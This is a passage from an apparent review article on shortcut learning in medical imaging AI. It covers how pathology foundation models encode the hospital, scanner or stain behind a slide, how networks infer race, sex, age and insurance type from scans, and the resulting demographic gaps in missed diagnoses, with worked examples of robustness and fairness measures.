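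The benchmark also cannot measure fairness by race, sex or age. Koh and colleagues describe metadata for the hospital and slide that each patch came from, but no demographic attributes. A method could raise accuracy at the fifth hospital while missing more tumours in one group of patients, and the results would not show it.

### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network already trained on many tissue images without diagnostic labels, instead of training a network from scratch. They then fit a small classifier to its features for each new task. During pretraining, the network typically learns to produce similar features for different views of the same patch, such as two overlapping crops. Grisi and colleagues explain that this rewards features that capture any recurring pattern in the images, and a laboratory's dye colour recurs as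 reliably as cell shape does.

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on 20,400 Camelyon patches from two of the Dutch hospitals, using a nearest-neighbour classifier that labels each patch by a majority vote of the 11 patches with the most similar features. The classifier separated tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 93–99%. Both hospitals supplied patches for the vote, so this was an internal test and doesn't show that foundation models have solved the problem in Camelyon17-WILDS.

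When the same classifier predicted the hospital instead of the tissue, its balanced accuracy was 91–100%. Even a network trained only on everyday photographs, included for comparison, reached 91%, so recognising the hospital evidently requires no special knowledge of tissue.

Researchers disagree about whether staining or the scanner contributes more to the signature. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the variation in data like theirs to staining. But Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found evidence that points to the scanner. Three of the five Camelyon hospitals used the same model of scanner, and each of the other two used a different one. The team plotted features from Phikon-v2, a widely used foundation model, along the two directions in which they varied most. Patches from the three hospitals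 with the same scanner model formed one cluster, and the other two hospitals each formed a separate cluster.

Filiot and colleagues also had an algorithm group the patches by similarity, without using any labels. They scored how well these groups matched the real categories, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour versus normal tissue. The three hospitals with the same scanner may also have stained their slides alike, so we can't tell from these results alone whether the scanner or the staining makes their patches similar.

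The PLISM dataset allows a more controlled comparison. Its makers cut neighbouring slices from one block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them in 13 different ways and scanned each slice on seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports a matching test of seven foundation models on these images. Given one patch, a model has to find the same spot of tissue among 256 candidates with a different scanner or stain. The models found it 75–98% of the time when only the scanner changed and 56–83% when only the stain changed.

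This suggests that the stain matters more than the scanner. However, patches from different scanners show the same slice of tissue, while patches with different stains show neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells. Differences between the cells may therefore cause some of the errors with different stains. The effect also depends on how unusual a hospital's equipment is. PLISM's 13 stains were chosen to differ, and the stains used in real laboratories may be more alike.

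Changing scanners can cause harm that AUROC does not measure. The same paper describes an experiment in which researchers scanned identical slides on several scanners. AUROC stayed about the same, but calibration shifted. A hospital that installed the model with its original threshold would diagnose too many or too few patients.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* is more encouraging. The study tested seven models on slides of sarcomas, a rare group of cancers, after staining and scanning the slides in several ways. Three foundation models (UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN) performed fairly well despite this variation, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. The benefit of adding a few slides is consistent with the large effect of a single slide in Camelyon17-WILDS.

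### When the hospital does predict the diagnosis

In most real collections of slides, hospitals differ in the diseases they contribute. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the largest public collections, has slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code predicts the cancer type perfectly. This perfect match somewhat overstates the problem, because an institution that contributed several cancers has a separate code for each but may well have stained them all in the same way. The link between stain and cancer type is strongest for institutions that sent only one kind of cancer, where a model can infer the diagnosis from the stain alone.

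An ordinary internal test on TCGA does not reveal whether a model relies on recognising the institution that supplied a slide. If developers split the slides at random, most institutions end up in both the training set and the test set, so recognising them helps the model in both. A stricter test keeps all of an institution's slides in one set or the other. Howard and colleagues studied these site signatures in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures* (2021). Grisi and colleagues cite that paper in warning that predictions may reflect how a laboratory prepared an image instead of the tissue in it.

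de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked for the same weakness in foundation models. They took 2,000 TCGA patches covering five types of cancer and five institutions, with ten slides for each combination of the two that was available. For each of ten foundation models, they trained one probe to identify the institution and another to identify the cancer. The probes were right about the institution 93–99% of the time and about the cancer 69–83% of the time. In every model, the institution was easier to recover than the disease.

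These probes show that the models encode the institution. To see whether this affects diagnosis, De Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier on breast and colon cancer, which all five institutions had supplied. For each misdiagnosed patch, they traced the neighbours that had voted for the wrong diagnosis. If the institution made no difference, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the same institution as the patch. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest neighbours.

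So the hospital affected the predicted diagnosis even though it was a poor guide to the true one. Labelling every patch "breast" would give the right answer a quarter of the time, and knowing the institution would not improve on that. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes this error because it compares all the features at once and cannot learn to disregard those that reflect the hospital.

A classifier that weights each feature separately could in principle ignore them, as in the example where adding two features cancelled out the patient's group. De Jong and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which learns such weights. Logistic regression made more errors on the patches that the nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the institution. This is weaker evidence, since an ambiguous patch would be hard for both classifiers.

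### The robustness index

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues turned this work into a public benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres. The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that took part, the benchmark has about 100,000 patches, and probes on the features of 20 foundation models identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy.

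Since every model encodes the hospital, the team needed a way to measure how strongly. Their robustness index depends on which patches a model places close together. Each neighbour of a patch falls into one of four types, according to whether it has the same tissue and comes from the same hospital. If both match, or neither does, there is no telling whether tissue or hospital brought the two patches together. The index therefore counts only the other two types:

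- SO: same tissue, other hospital
- OS: other tissue, same hospital

Robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

A score of 1 means that all the informative neighbours share the patch's tissue, and a score of 0 means that they all share its hospital. Here is a made-up count for three patches with 11 neighbours each. SS stands for neighbours that match the patch in both tissue and hospital, and OO for those that match in neither.

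| | SS | SO | OS | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The index is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40, so the hospital has slightly more influence than the tissue. Patch 2 contributes nothing because all its neighbours match it in both tissue and hospital.

Scores from January 2025 are on a different scale. De Jong and colleagues had divided the number of neighbours with the same tissue by the number from the same hospital:

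Earlier index = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

For the three patches this gives 26 / 28 = 0.93, which is a poor score on the old scale but would be excellent on the new one. Tissue and hospital are evenly matched at 1 on the old scale and at 0.5 on the new one. The old scale has no upper limit, and its scores are pulled towards 1 because the SS neighbours are counted in both the numerator and the denominator. De Jong and colleagues reported old-scale scores from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1.

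On the new scale, the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877, as *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports. These are averages, and they conceal large differences between datasets. Filiot and colleagues ran the benchmark on ten models, including these six:

| Model | TCGA | Camelyon | Oesophagus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.838 | 0.862 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
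| Virchow2 | 0.822 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.858 | 0.478 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | 0.803 | 0.544 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.737 | 0.382 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.619 | 0.019 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

Phikon-v2's score of 0.019 on Camelyon means that 98% of the informative neighbours came from the same hospital but showed the wrong tissue type. Yet in tests by Grisi and colleagues, the same model separated tumour from normal tissue on Camelyon with 95% accuracy. Both results are possible because PathoROB includes plenty of tumour and normal patches from each hospital. A tumour patch from Utrecht is usually surrounded by other tumour patches from Utrecht, so it gets the right label. If all the other Utrecht patches were normal, the tumour patch's nearest neighbours would probably be among them, and the diagnosis would be wrong.

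More training data seems to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data, and BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data and models trained on both images and text scored best. But Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, scored 0.013 on Camelyon in the tests by Grisi and colleagues, while CONCH, trained on images and text, scored 0.662 with about 21,000 slides. The network trained on everyday photographs scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models. Pretraining on tissue can evidently make a model more sensitive to the hospital, though it also made nearly all of these models better at recognising tumours.

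### Patches that the index leaves out

Grisi and colleagues found a flaw in the index. It leaves out patches that have no informative neighbour, as Patch 2 in the example illustrates. On Camelyon, only 10–46% of the patches, depending on the model, had an informative neighbour among their nearest 11. Two models' scores can therefore describe different sets of patches, and each set may be a small minority of the total.

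Their alternative gives every patch a score. For each patch, they search outwards until they have found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, and compare the average distances:

Margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

The margin is positive if the patch lies closer to the same tissue from another hospital, and negative if it lies closer to different tissue from its own hospital. For example, a patch at a distance of 0.2 from its OS neighbours (different tissue, same hospital) and 0.3 from its SO neighbours (same tissue, different hospital) has a margin of −0.2.

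This hardly changes the ranking of the models. The rank correlation between the typical margin and the robustness index on Camelyon was 0.95, so despite the missing patches, the index is a fair guide to which models are better. The new measure is more useful for showing variation within a model. On Camelyon, the share of patches with a zero or negative margin ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Even Virchow2, which tied for the best typical margin, had 13%. On all three datasets, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin in every model, so a good average score doesn't guarantee a reliable result for an individual patient.

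Neither measure can show which part of a hospital's signature is responsible, because both need a label for every hospital. That label lumps together the stain, the scanner and anything else that differs between hospitals, possibly including the patients.

### From features to wrong diagnoses

Whether any of this harms patients depends on how the classifier uses the features. Kömen and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on a series of datasets in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis more and more closely. They kept the total number of images from each hospital and with each diagnosis the same, and changed only how many images with each diagnosis came from each hospital.

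The team measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). With two hospitals of equal size and equal numbers of ill and healthy patients overall, V is simply the difference in prevalence. For 400 slides, it works out like this:

| V | Hospital A: cancer / benign | Hospital B: cancer / benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 / 50 | 50 / 150 |
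| 1 | 200 / 0 | 0 / 200 |

In the example with prevalences of 30% and 2%, V is 0.38, so intermediate values are realistic. At V = 1, hospital and diagnosis match perfectly in the training data, and no method could learn from those labels alone whether it should predict the hospital or the diagnosis.

The test images always include equal numbers of each diagnosis from each hospital, so a classifier that ignored the hospital would do about equally well whatever the training mix. If accuracy falls as V rises, the classifier has started using the hospital to predict the diagnosis. The test therefore shows whether the classifier uses hospital information, not only whether that information is encoded.

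Accuracy fell, sometimes with serious consequences. In one case BIFOLD describes, a model confidently classified a patch of clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. The journal version of the study reports major diagnostic errors and covers single patches, whole slides, clustering and searches for similar cases. Correcting the features afterwards reduced the risk of such errors but did not eliminate it.

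Grisi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 20 models to see whether the robustness index had predicted the loss of accuracy. They measured the share of its advantage over guessing that each classifier lost, averaged over the whole range of V. PathoROB instead averages the relative fall in accuracy. On a task with two answers, that treats a fall from 60% to 50% the same as a fall from 95% to 79%, although the first classifier has been reduced to guessing and the second has lost about a third of its advantage.

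Models with a higher robustness index lost less performance. When the test images came from the training hospitals, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 on the three datasets. For images from new hospitals, the team's own margin still predicted the losses, but less well (0.64 to 0.85). This is expected, because unfamiliar images as well as the shortcut reduce a classifier's performance at a new hospital.

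The team also tested four foundation models that produce a single set of features for a whole slide. They used 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden, with equal numbers of cancerous and benign slides from each. On average over the range of V, MOOZY lost 6.5% of its advantage over guessing, PRISM 7.8%, TITAN 18.9% and Prov-GigaPath 24.5%. A probe for the hospital would have missed these differences, because the hospital was almost perfectly recoverable from all four models and the probe's results would have been nearly the same.

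## How can a model tell a patient's race or sex from a scan?

Men and women differ in breast tissue, skeleton and heart size, so it isn't surprising that a network can tell them apart on a scan. Networks can also recognise a patient's race on chest X-rays almost without error, which is more puzzling because radiologists widely believe that a scan does not reveal it. Researchers still disagree about what the networks detect. Part of the signal seems to come from how staff take the X-ray, which would link demographic shortcuts to the acquisition shortcuts of the previous sections.

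### Sex and age

A heat map in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) shows a network relying on breast tissue and the shoulder blades to recognise a woman. Networks can also recognise sex from ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues trained a network on 99,909 such videos from Stanford. At Stanford, it recognised sex with an AUROC of 0.93 and its age estimates were off by an average of 7.4 years. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, the figures were 0.85 and 9.3 years. Both predictions have a known anatomical basis, because hearts differ between the sexes and change with age, and doctors have separate ultrasound reference values for different ages. Standard heart measurements hardly vary with race.

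Models can also tell sex from photographs of the retina, but how they do it is less clear. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to strengthen or weaken one visible trait of a picture at a time, and recorded which traits changed a network's prediction. Making the blood vessels behind the retina more visible pushed the prediction towards "male", the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists suspected that something peculiar to the dataset was responsible, such as short-sightedness being more common in one sex.

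Some cues, such as make-up, are not anatomical. In photographs of the outside of the eye, thicker eyeliner made a network more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel suspected that the network had learned this link through make-up.

### Recognising self-reported race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used chest X-rays from three collections (MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta) and four other types of scan. This table shows how well the networks recognised Black patients among Asian, Black and White patients on chest X-rays, and how well they told Black patients from White patients on the other scans.

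| Type of scan | Patients in each collection used for training | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 53,073–90,518 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |

The race networks lost very little accuracy at new hospitals, unlike the pneumonia networks, which lost accuracy because they had learned facts about their own hospitals. Whatever the race networks detected must therefore be present in scans from Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. Newer models can also identify race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a study of a model trained on X-rays and text, found that the model's features contained considerably more information about race than radiologists could read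 from the images.

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how that person identifies, and they note that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. An AUROC of 0.97 therefore shows that something in the images differs, on average, between people who report different races, but not that races are biological categories. Diet, work, illness or medical care could each produce such a difference. The result is also specific to American categories and hospitals. The team left out Native American patients because there were too few, and Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them inconsistently.

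### Testing the simple explanations

Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether facts about the patients could predict race without the image, to find out what the networks detected.

- **Body build.** Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the image networks still scored 0.92–0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. This rules out body-mass index as the explanation, though two people with the same index can carry their fat in different places.
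- **Breast density.** On its own it reached 0.54, and with age 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms themselves.
- **Disease.** The diagnoses reached at most 0.61. On X-rays with no recorded abnormality, the network still recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.95, so it did not need visible disease.
- **All of these together.** Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached 0.65 at Emory, where the image networks scored above 0.95.

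The paper also lists a result that fits less well, an AUROC of 0.75 for a model trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group. Disease may therefore contribute more than the other tests suggest. However, balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set would also lower the score.

The team then degraded the X-rays themselves, mostly using MIMIC-CXR.

| What the network received | AUROC for race |
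|---|---|
| Brightest pixels, such as bone, clipped | 0.96 |
| Image of 160 × 160 pixels or larger | Above 0.95 |
| Image with noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.64–0.72 |
| Image with the regions highlighted by heat maps covered | 0.67 or more |
| Average brightness of different tissues only | 0.50 |

The team clipped the brightest pixels to test whether the network relied on bone density, which some studies report to be higher in Black patients. The result makes dense bone unlikely to be the only explanation, but the team could not check how much bone remained visible. Even with images of 4 × 4 pixels, the network predicted race better than chance.

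The team used filters to separate fine texture from broad shapes. A low-pass filter keeps the shapes and removes the texture, and the network could still identify race until the image was badly blurred. A high-pass filter does the reverse, and the network could still identify race from the filtered images even though the team's radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. Location did not matter much. When the team divided each X-ray into nine squares, removing any one of them made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image.

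These tests show that no single cue is necessary, but a cue may still contribute. If bone and soft tissue each carried enough information to identify race, removing either one would leave the AUROC unchanged, because a network trained without one could learn to use the other.

A signal spread over the whole image could also come from exposure or processing, which affect every pixel. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite earlier work that recognised race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. Their own experiment suggests that local contrast is not essential. They trained a network to classify disease using MIMIC-CXR, then used a probe to recover race from its features. The probe's AUROC was 0.64 whether or not they had first evened out the contrast within small areas of each X-ray. This is well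 below 0.97, as expected for a network not trained to recognise race.

Gichoya and colleagues thought it unlikely that models recognise race from differences in how patients are imaged. Networks trained on images from one machine or one hospital location still recognised race, and the team assumed that staff at Boston and Stanford imaged patients the same way regardless of race. Later work casts doubt on that assumption.

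### Differences in how staff take the X-ray

Bedridden patients usually get an AP view, taken from the front, instead of a PA view. If one racial group is bedridden more often, the view gives a clue to race even when all the scans come from one machine. Lotter (2024) tested such technical explanations in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race*. According to Sutariya and Petersen, technical parameters such as the view were major contributors to race recognition. Lotter also found that correcting for these parameters made underdiagnosis less unequal.

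A made-up example shows how one cause can produce both effects. Suppose 60% of the X-rays in group 1 and 30% of those in group 2 are PA views. For any yes-or-no feature,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share in group 1 − share in group 2)

so a network that recognised only the view would identify the group with an AUROC of 0.65. Now suppose a disease model gives PA images lower scores, because patients who can stand are usually less ill. With one threshold for everyone, it misses 30% of the ill patients with PA images and 10% of those with AP images. If ill patients have the same mix of views as the rest of their group, the results are:

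| | PA images | AP images | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16% |

The fairness gap is six percentage points, even though the model does not use the patient's group. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the model misses 18% of ill patients in both, would close the gap without anyone needing to know a patient's race. Lotter's result suggests that part of the underdiagnosis in real chest X-ray models, though not necessarily all of it, has a similar cause.

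The view can't be the whole explanation of race recognition. By the same formula, a single yes-or-no feature would have to differ by 94 percentage points between the two groups to give an AUROC of 0.97. Sex is another possible cue. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that women account for 60% of the images of Black patients in MIMIC-CXR and 43% of those of White patients. Recognising sex perfectly would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.58. A network would have to combine many such cues to reach 0.97.

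When a model recognises race less accurately, a few cues may be enough to explain its performance. In the ultrasound study by Duffy and colleagues, the Stanford network recognised race with AUROCs of 0.71–0.74 on Stanford data and 0.63–0.71 on Cedars-Sinai data. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54–0.60. Using only patients' other illnesses, such as high blood pressure and kidney disease, it was possible to separate White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, and many of these illnesses are visible on ultrasound.

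The team then varied the link between race and sex in the data. When half of each racial group was male, the AUROC for predicting race was 0.57. It rose towards 0.84 as they moved to a dataset in which every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman. Linking race to age had a similar effect. But linking race to sex or age barely changed how well networks predicted sex or age, so race added little information of its own.

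Duffy and colleagues conclude that networks may recognise race through such confounders. Their conclusion is convincing for heart ultrasound, but they caution against applying it to other kinds of scan. Age, sex, disease and body build explained far less of the result in the Emory X-rays.

### Differences between bodies

The cleanest way to test whether anatomy reveals race is to compare people who were scanned in the same way. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) used heart MRI scans of 218 Black and 218 White volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The groups matched in age and sex, and all the scans came from one scanner with the same settings. A neural network still told the groups apart with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

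The heart contributed little. Cropping the images tightly around it reduced accuracy to 55%, while blurring only the heart reduced accuracy to 91%. When the researchers inspected the heat maps by eye, the strongest region was an image artefact in 50% of them, a part of the body outside the heart (such as the fat under the skin) in 42%, and the heart in 6%. MRI artefacts can depend on the patient's body, since layers of skin and fat sometimes reappear as faint copies elsewhere in the image.

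Equipment can't explain this result, so body composition probably does. The Black volunteers had a higher average body-mass index (28.6 compared with 26.9), a difference that diet and income can produce. The test set had only 84 people. The 55% may also understate what the heart reveals, because a network given only experts' outlines of the heart chambers reached 74%.

On chest X-rays, anatomy and positioning are harder to separate. Lang and colleagues used their image generator on a network that predicted whether a patient was Black. They describe three traits that changed its prediction:

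| Trait made stronger | Effect on the prediction "Black" | What the panel suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Bones stand out more | More likely | Bone density, for biological or environmental reasons |
| Larger upper lungs | Less likely | Differences in lung disease or in screening for it |
| Higher collarbones | Less likely | AP or PA view |

Collarbones sit higher on AP images, and the training data had a higher ratio of White to Black patients among AP images than among PA ones. The network could therefore have learned to recognize the view, as in Lotter's explanation. The effect of bone does not contradict the clipping test by Gichoya and colleagues, because a network may use bone when it is visible and rely on other features when it isn't. Lang and colleagues stress that their method produces hypotheses and cannot establish causes.

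Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *RadDiff* that race recognition depends largely on non-biological confounders rather than anatomy. They trained a network to recognise race and selected the X-rays that it classified, with more than 95% confidence, as coming from White or Asian patients. A system built from language and image models then described how the two sets differed. For White patients, it listed medical devices and abnormalities, such as the position of a catheter tip. For Asian patients, seven of its ten leading descriptions concerned normal findings.

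Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The system describes images in the language of radiology reports, so it would probably not describe a subtle difference in texture or body shape that radiologists don't write down. On a benchmark with known answers, its first description was right only 47% of the time. The network that predicted race was right only about 75% of the time, so it may have missed much of what Gichoya and colleagues' networks detected.

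Anatomy and acquisition therefore both seem to contribute, in proportions that probably vary with the type of scan. Standardising the view and exposure would remove some of the race signal from chest X-rays, but the MRI result suggests that much of it could remain.

### Health insurance

Networks can also predict a patient's type of health insurance, a social fact with no anatomical definition. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell patients with private insurance from those with Medicaid or Medicare, the main public programmes in the United States. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, so insurance is a rough guide to wealth. Medicare covers nearly everyone from the age of 65, so the team excluded older patients. They also excluded X-rays with a recorded abnormality or a medical device.

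The best network predicted insurance type with an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. With randomly assigned insurance labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5. As with race, the signal was spread across the image. Removing any one of nine squares barely lowered the AUROC, and a single square on its own gave 0.59–0.64. The upper and middle chest were the most informative.

Chen and colleagues think that age, sex and race are unlikely to explain how a network can predict a patient's insurance. The three together predicted insurance with an AUROC of at most 0.59, and a network trained only on White patients did almost as well on MIMIC-CXR (0.695). The second result is good evidence that race isn't the explanation. The evidence against age is weaker, because the team sorted patients into just three age bands, while a network can estimate age much more finely. Jabbour and colleagues suspected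 that their own network used age to predict insurance, because it focused on joints and the edges of bones.

Health is another possible explanation. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare only through a long-term disability or certain serious illnesses, which may leave traces on an X-ray reported as normal. Chen and colleagues suggest lasting effects of nutrition, stress and illness on the body. They consider differences between hospitals a less likely cause because their best result came from a single hospital. But Zech and colleagues could distinguish departments within one hospital, and Chen's team mixed AP and PA views, so differences in how staff took the images could still contribute.

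## Do models use race, sex and age when they diagnose, and who is harmed?

A disease model that uses a patient's race, sex or age can be expected to misdiagnose some groups more often than others, and researchers have measured many such fairness gaps. These gaps harm patients whatever their cause, but they do not prove that a model has learned a shortcut, because several other things can produce them.

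### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Much of the later work responds to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained DenseNet-121, a widely used network design, on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and then on all three together (707,626 images). They measured underdiagnosis as the share of ill patients whom the network labelled "no finding", meaning that it detected none of the listed diseases. If a hospital used the network to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would have to wait.

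On MIMIC-CXR, the network underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid more often than others. Belonging to two of these groups often raised the underdiagnosis rate further. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. On CheXpert, the rates were highest for women and for patients aged 20–40. On ChestX-ray14, by contrast, they were highest for men and for patients over 80, but the test set contained few patients that old, and the images come from an NIH hospital that admits only people whose illness it is studying. The race and insurance results come from MIMIC-CXR alone, which recorded these details only for patients who had been in intensive care.

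In a later study with the same network design, Glocker and colleagues found that the underdiagnosis rate was 6 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients on MIMIC-CXR, and 3 points higher on CheXpert. The difference between women and men was 2 points on MIMIC-CXR and close to zero on CheXpert. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on the features of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. On CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rate was 14–17 points higher for patients under 40 than for those aged 60 to 80, and the gap between Black and White patients was about 10 points. The two teams set their thresholds differently, which may partly explain why their results on race differ.

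### Cancer slides

Vaidya and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in pathology. They trained models on The Cancer Genome Atlas and a European atlas of brain tumours, both made up mostly of White patients, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, the models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients in all three tasks:

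| Task | Gap between White and Black patients |
|---|---|
| Telling subtypes of breast cancer apart | 3.7% |
| Telling subtypes of lung cancer apart | 10.9% |
| Predicting a mutation (IDH1) that affects how a brain tumour responds to treatment | 16% |

Giving more weight to under-represented groups during training barely helped. Features from foundation models narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Some of the groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

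In 2025, a team at Harvard Medical School ran a broader test of four pathology models on 20 types of cancer. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* reports gaps by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models found it harder to tell subtypes of lung cancer apart when the patient was African American or male, and subtypes of breast cancer when the patient was younger. Pathology gaps therefore depend heavily on the task, and they don't always affect the groups that fare worst on chest X-rays.

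### Models that learn from reports

Newer X-ray models often learn from images paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares one of them, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero matched or outperformed the radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUROCs of 0.92–0.94, but the rate at which it missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18–40 than for women over 80.

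The same study examined 48 findings on PadChest. The gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. The most extreme gaps come from small samples. A 24-point sex gap for multiple nodules is based on 102 images, and a 100-point age gap for breathing tubes in the neck is based on 163. Compared with a DenseNet trained on disease labels, CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR but generally larger ones on the other four collections, so training without those labels does not reliably reduce the gaps.

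A small gap between groups can mean that a model does poorly for all of them. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of models that write X-ray reports, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest race and age gaps on a measure of report quality, but its overall score was 16, less than half the 34 that the study's own model reached.

### One threshold, two miss rates

Suppose a model scores a chest X-ray only by how dense the shadows on the lungs are. For every patient, a faint shadow means a 10% risk of disease, a moderate one 50% and a dense one 90%, and the model's scores equal these risks. The hospital flags everyone who scores above 30%. Two groups of 1,000 patients differ only in how many have each kind of shadow.

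| | Faint | Moderate | Dense | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 20 of 660 (3%) | 160 of 340 (47%) |
| Group 2 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 60 of 340 (18%) | 120 of 660 (18%) |

The model uses only a sign of the disease. It is calibrated in both groups and has an AUROC of 0.86 in each. But it misses 18% of the ill patients in group 2 and 3% of those in group 1, because more of the ill patients in group 2 have faint shadows. To equalise the miss rates, the hospital would have to flag some patients in group 2 while clearing patients in group 1 with identical X-rays.

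Another measure, the share of cleared patients who are ill, shows no gap, since it is 10% in each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the two measures also disagreed in real data. The share of cleared patients who were ill was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the pattern in underdiagnosis. The researchers still argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal, because a missed patient goes untreated whatever the statistical reason.

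They also found that the groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer healthy patients wrongly called ill. They took this as a sign that the network selectively underdiagnoses these groups, because random errors would raise both rates. But the example has the same pattern, with 18% of healthy patients flagged as ill in group 2 and 47% in group 1, even though its model treats everyone alike. The pattern therefore rules out random error but doesn't show that the network is biased.

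Prevalence also differs between the two groups (66% and 34%), but that alone would not create the gap. If ill patients looked the same in both groups and one group simply had fewer of them, a score based on signs of disease would miss the same share of ill patients in each. A difference in prevalence can contribute to the gap if it comes with a different mix of mild and severe disease, which would be an alternative to the shortcut explanation. It can also contribute if a network learns that one group is ill less often and lowers that group's scores, but that is itself a demographic shortcut.

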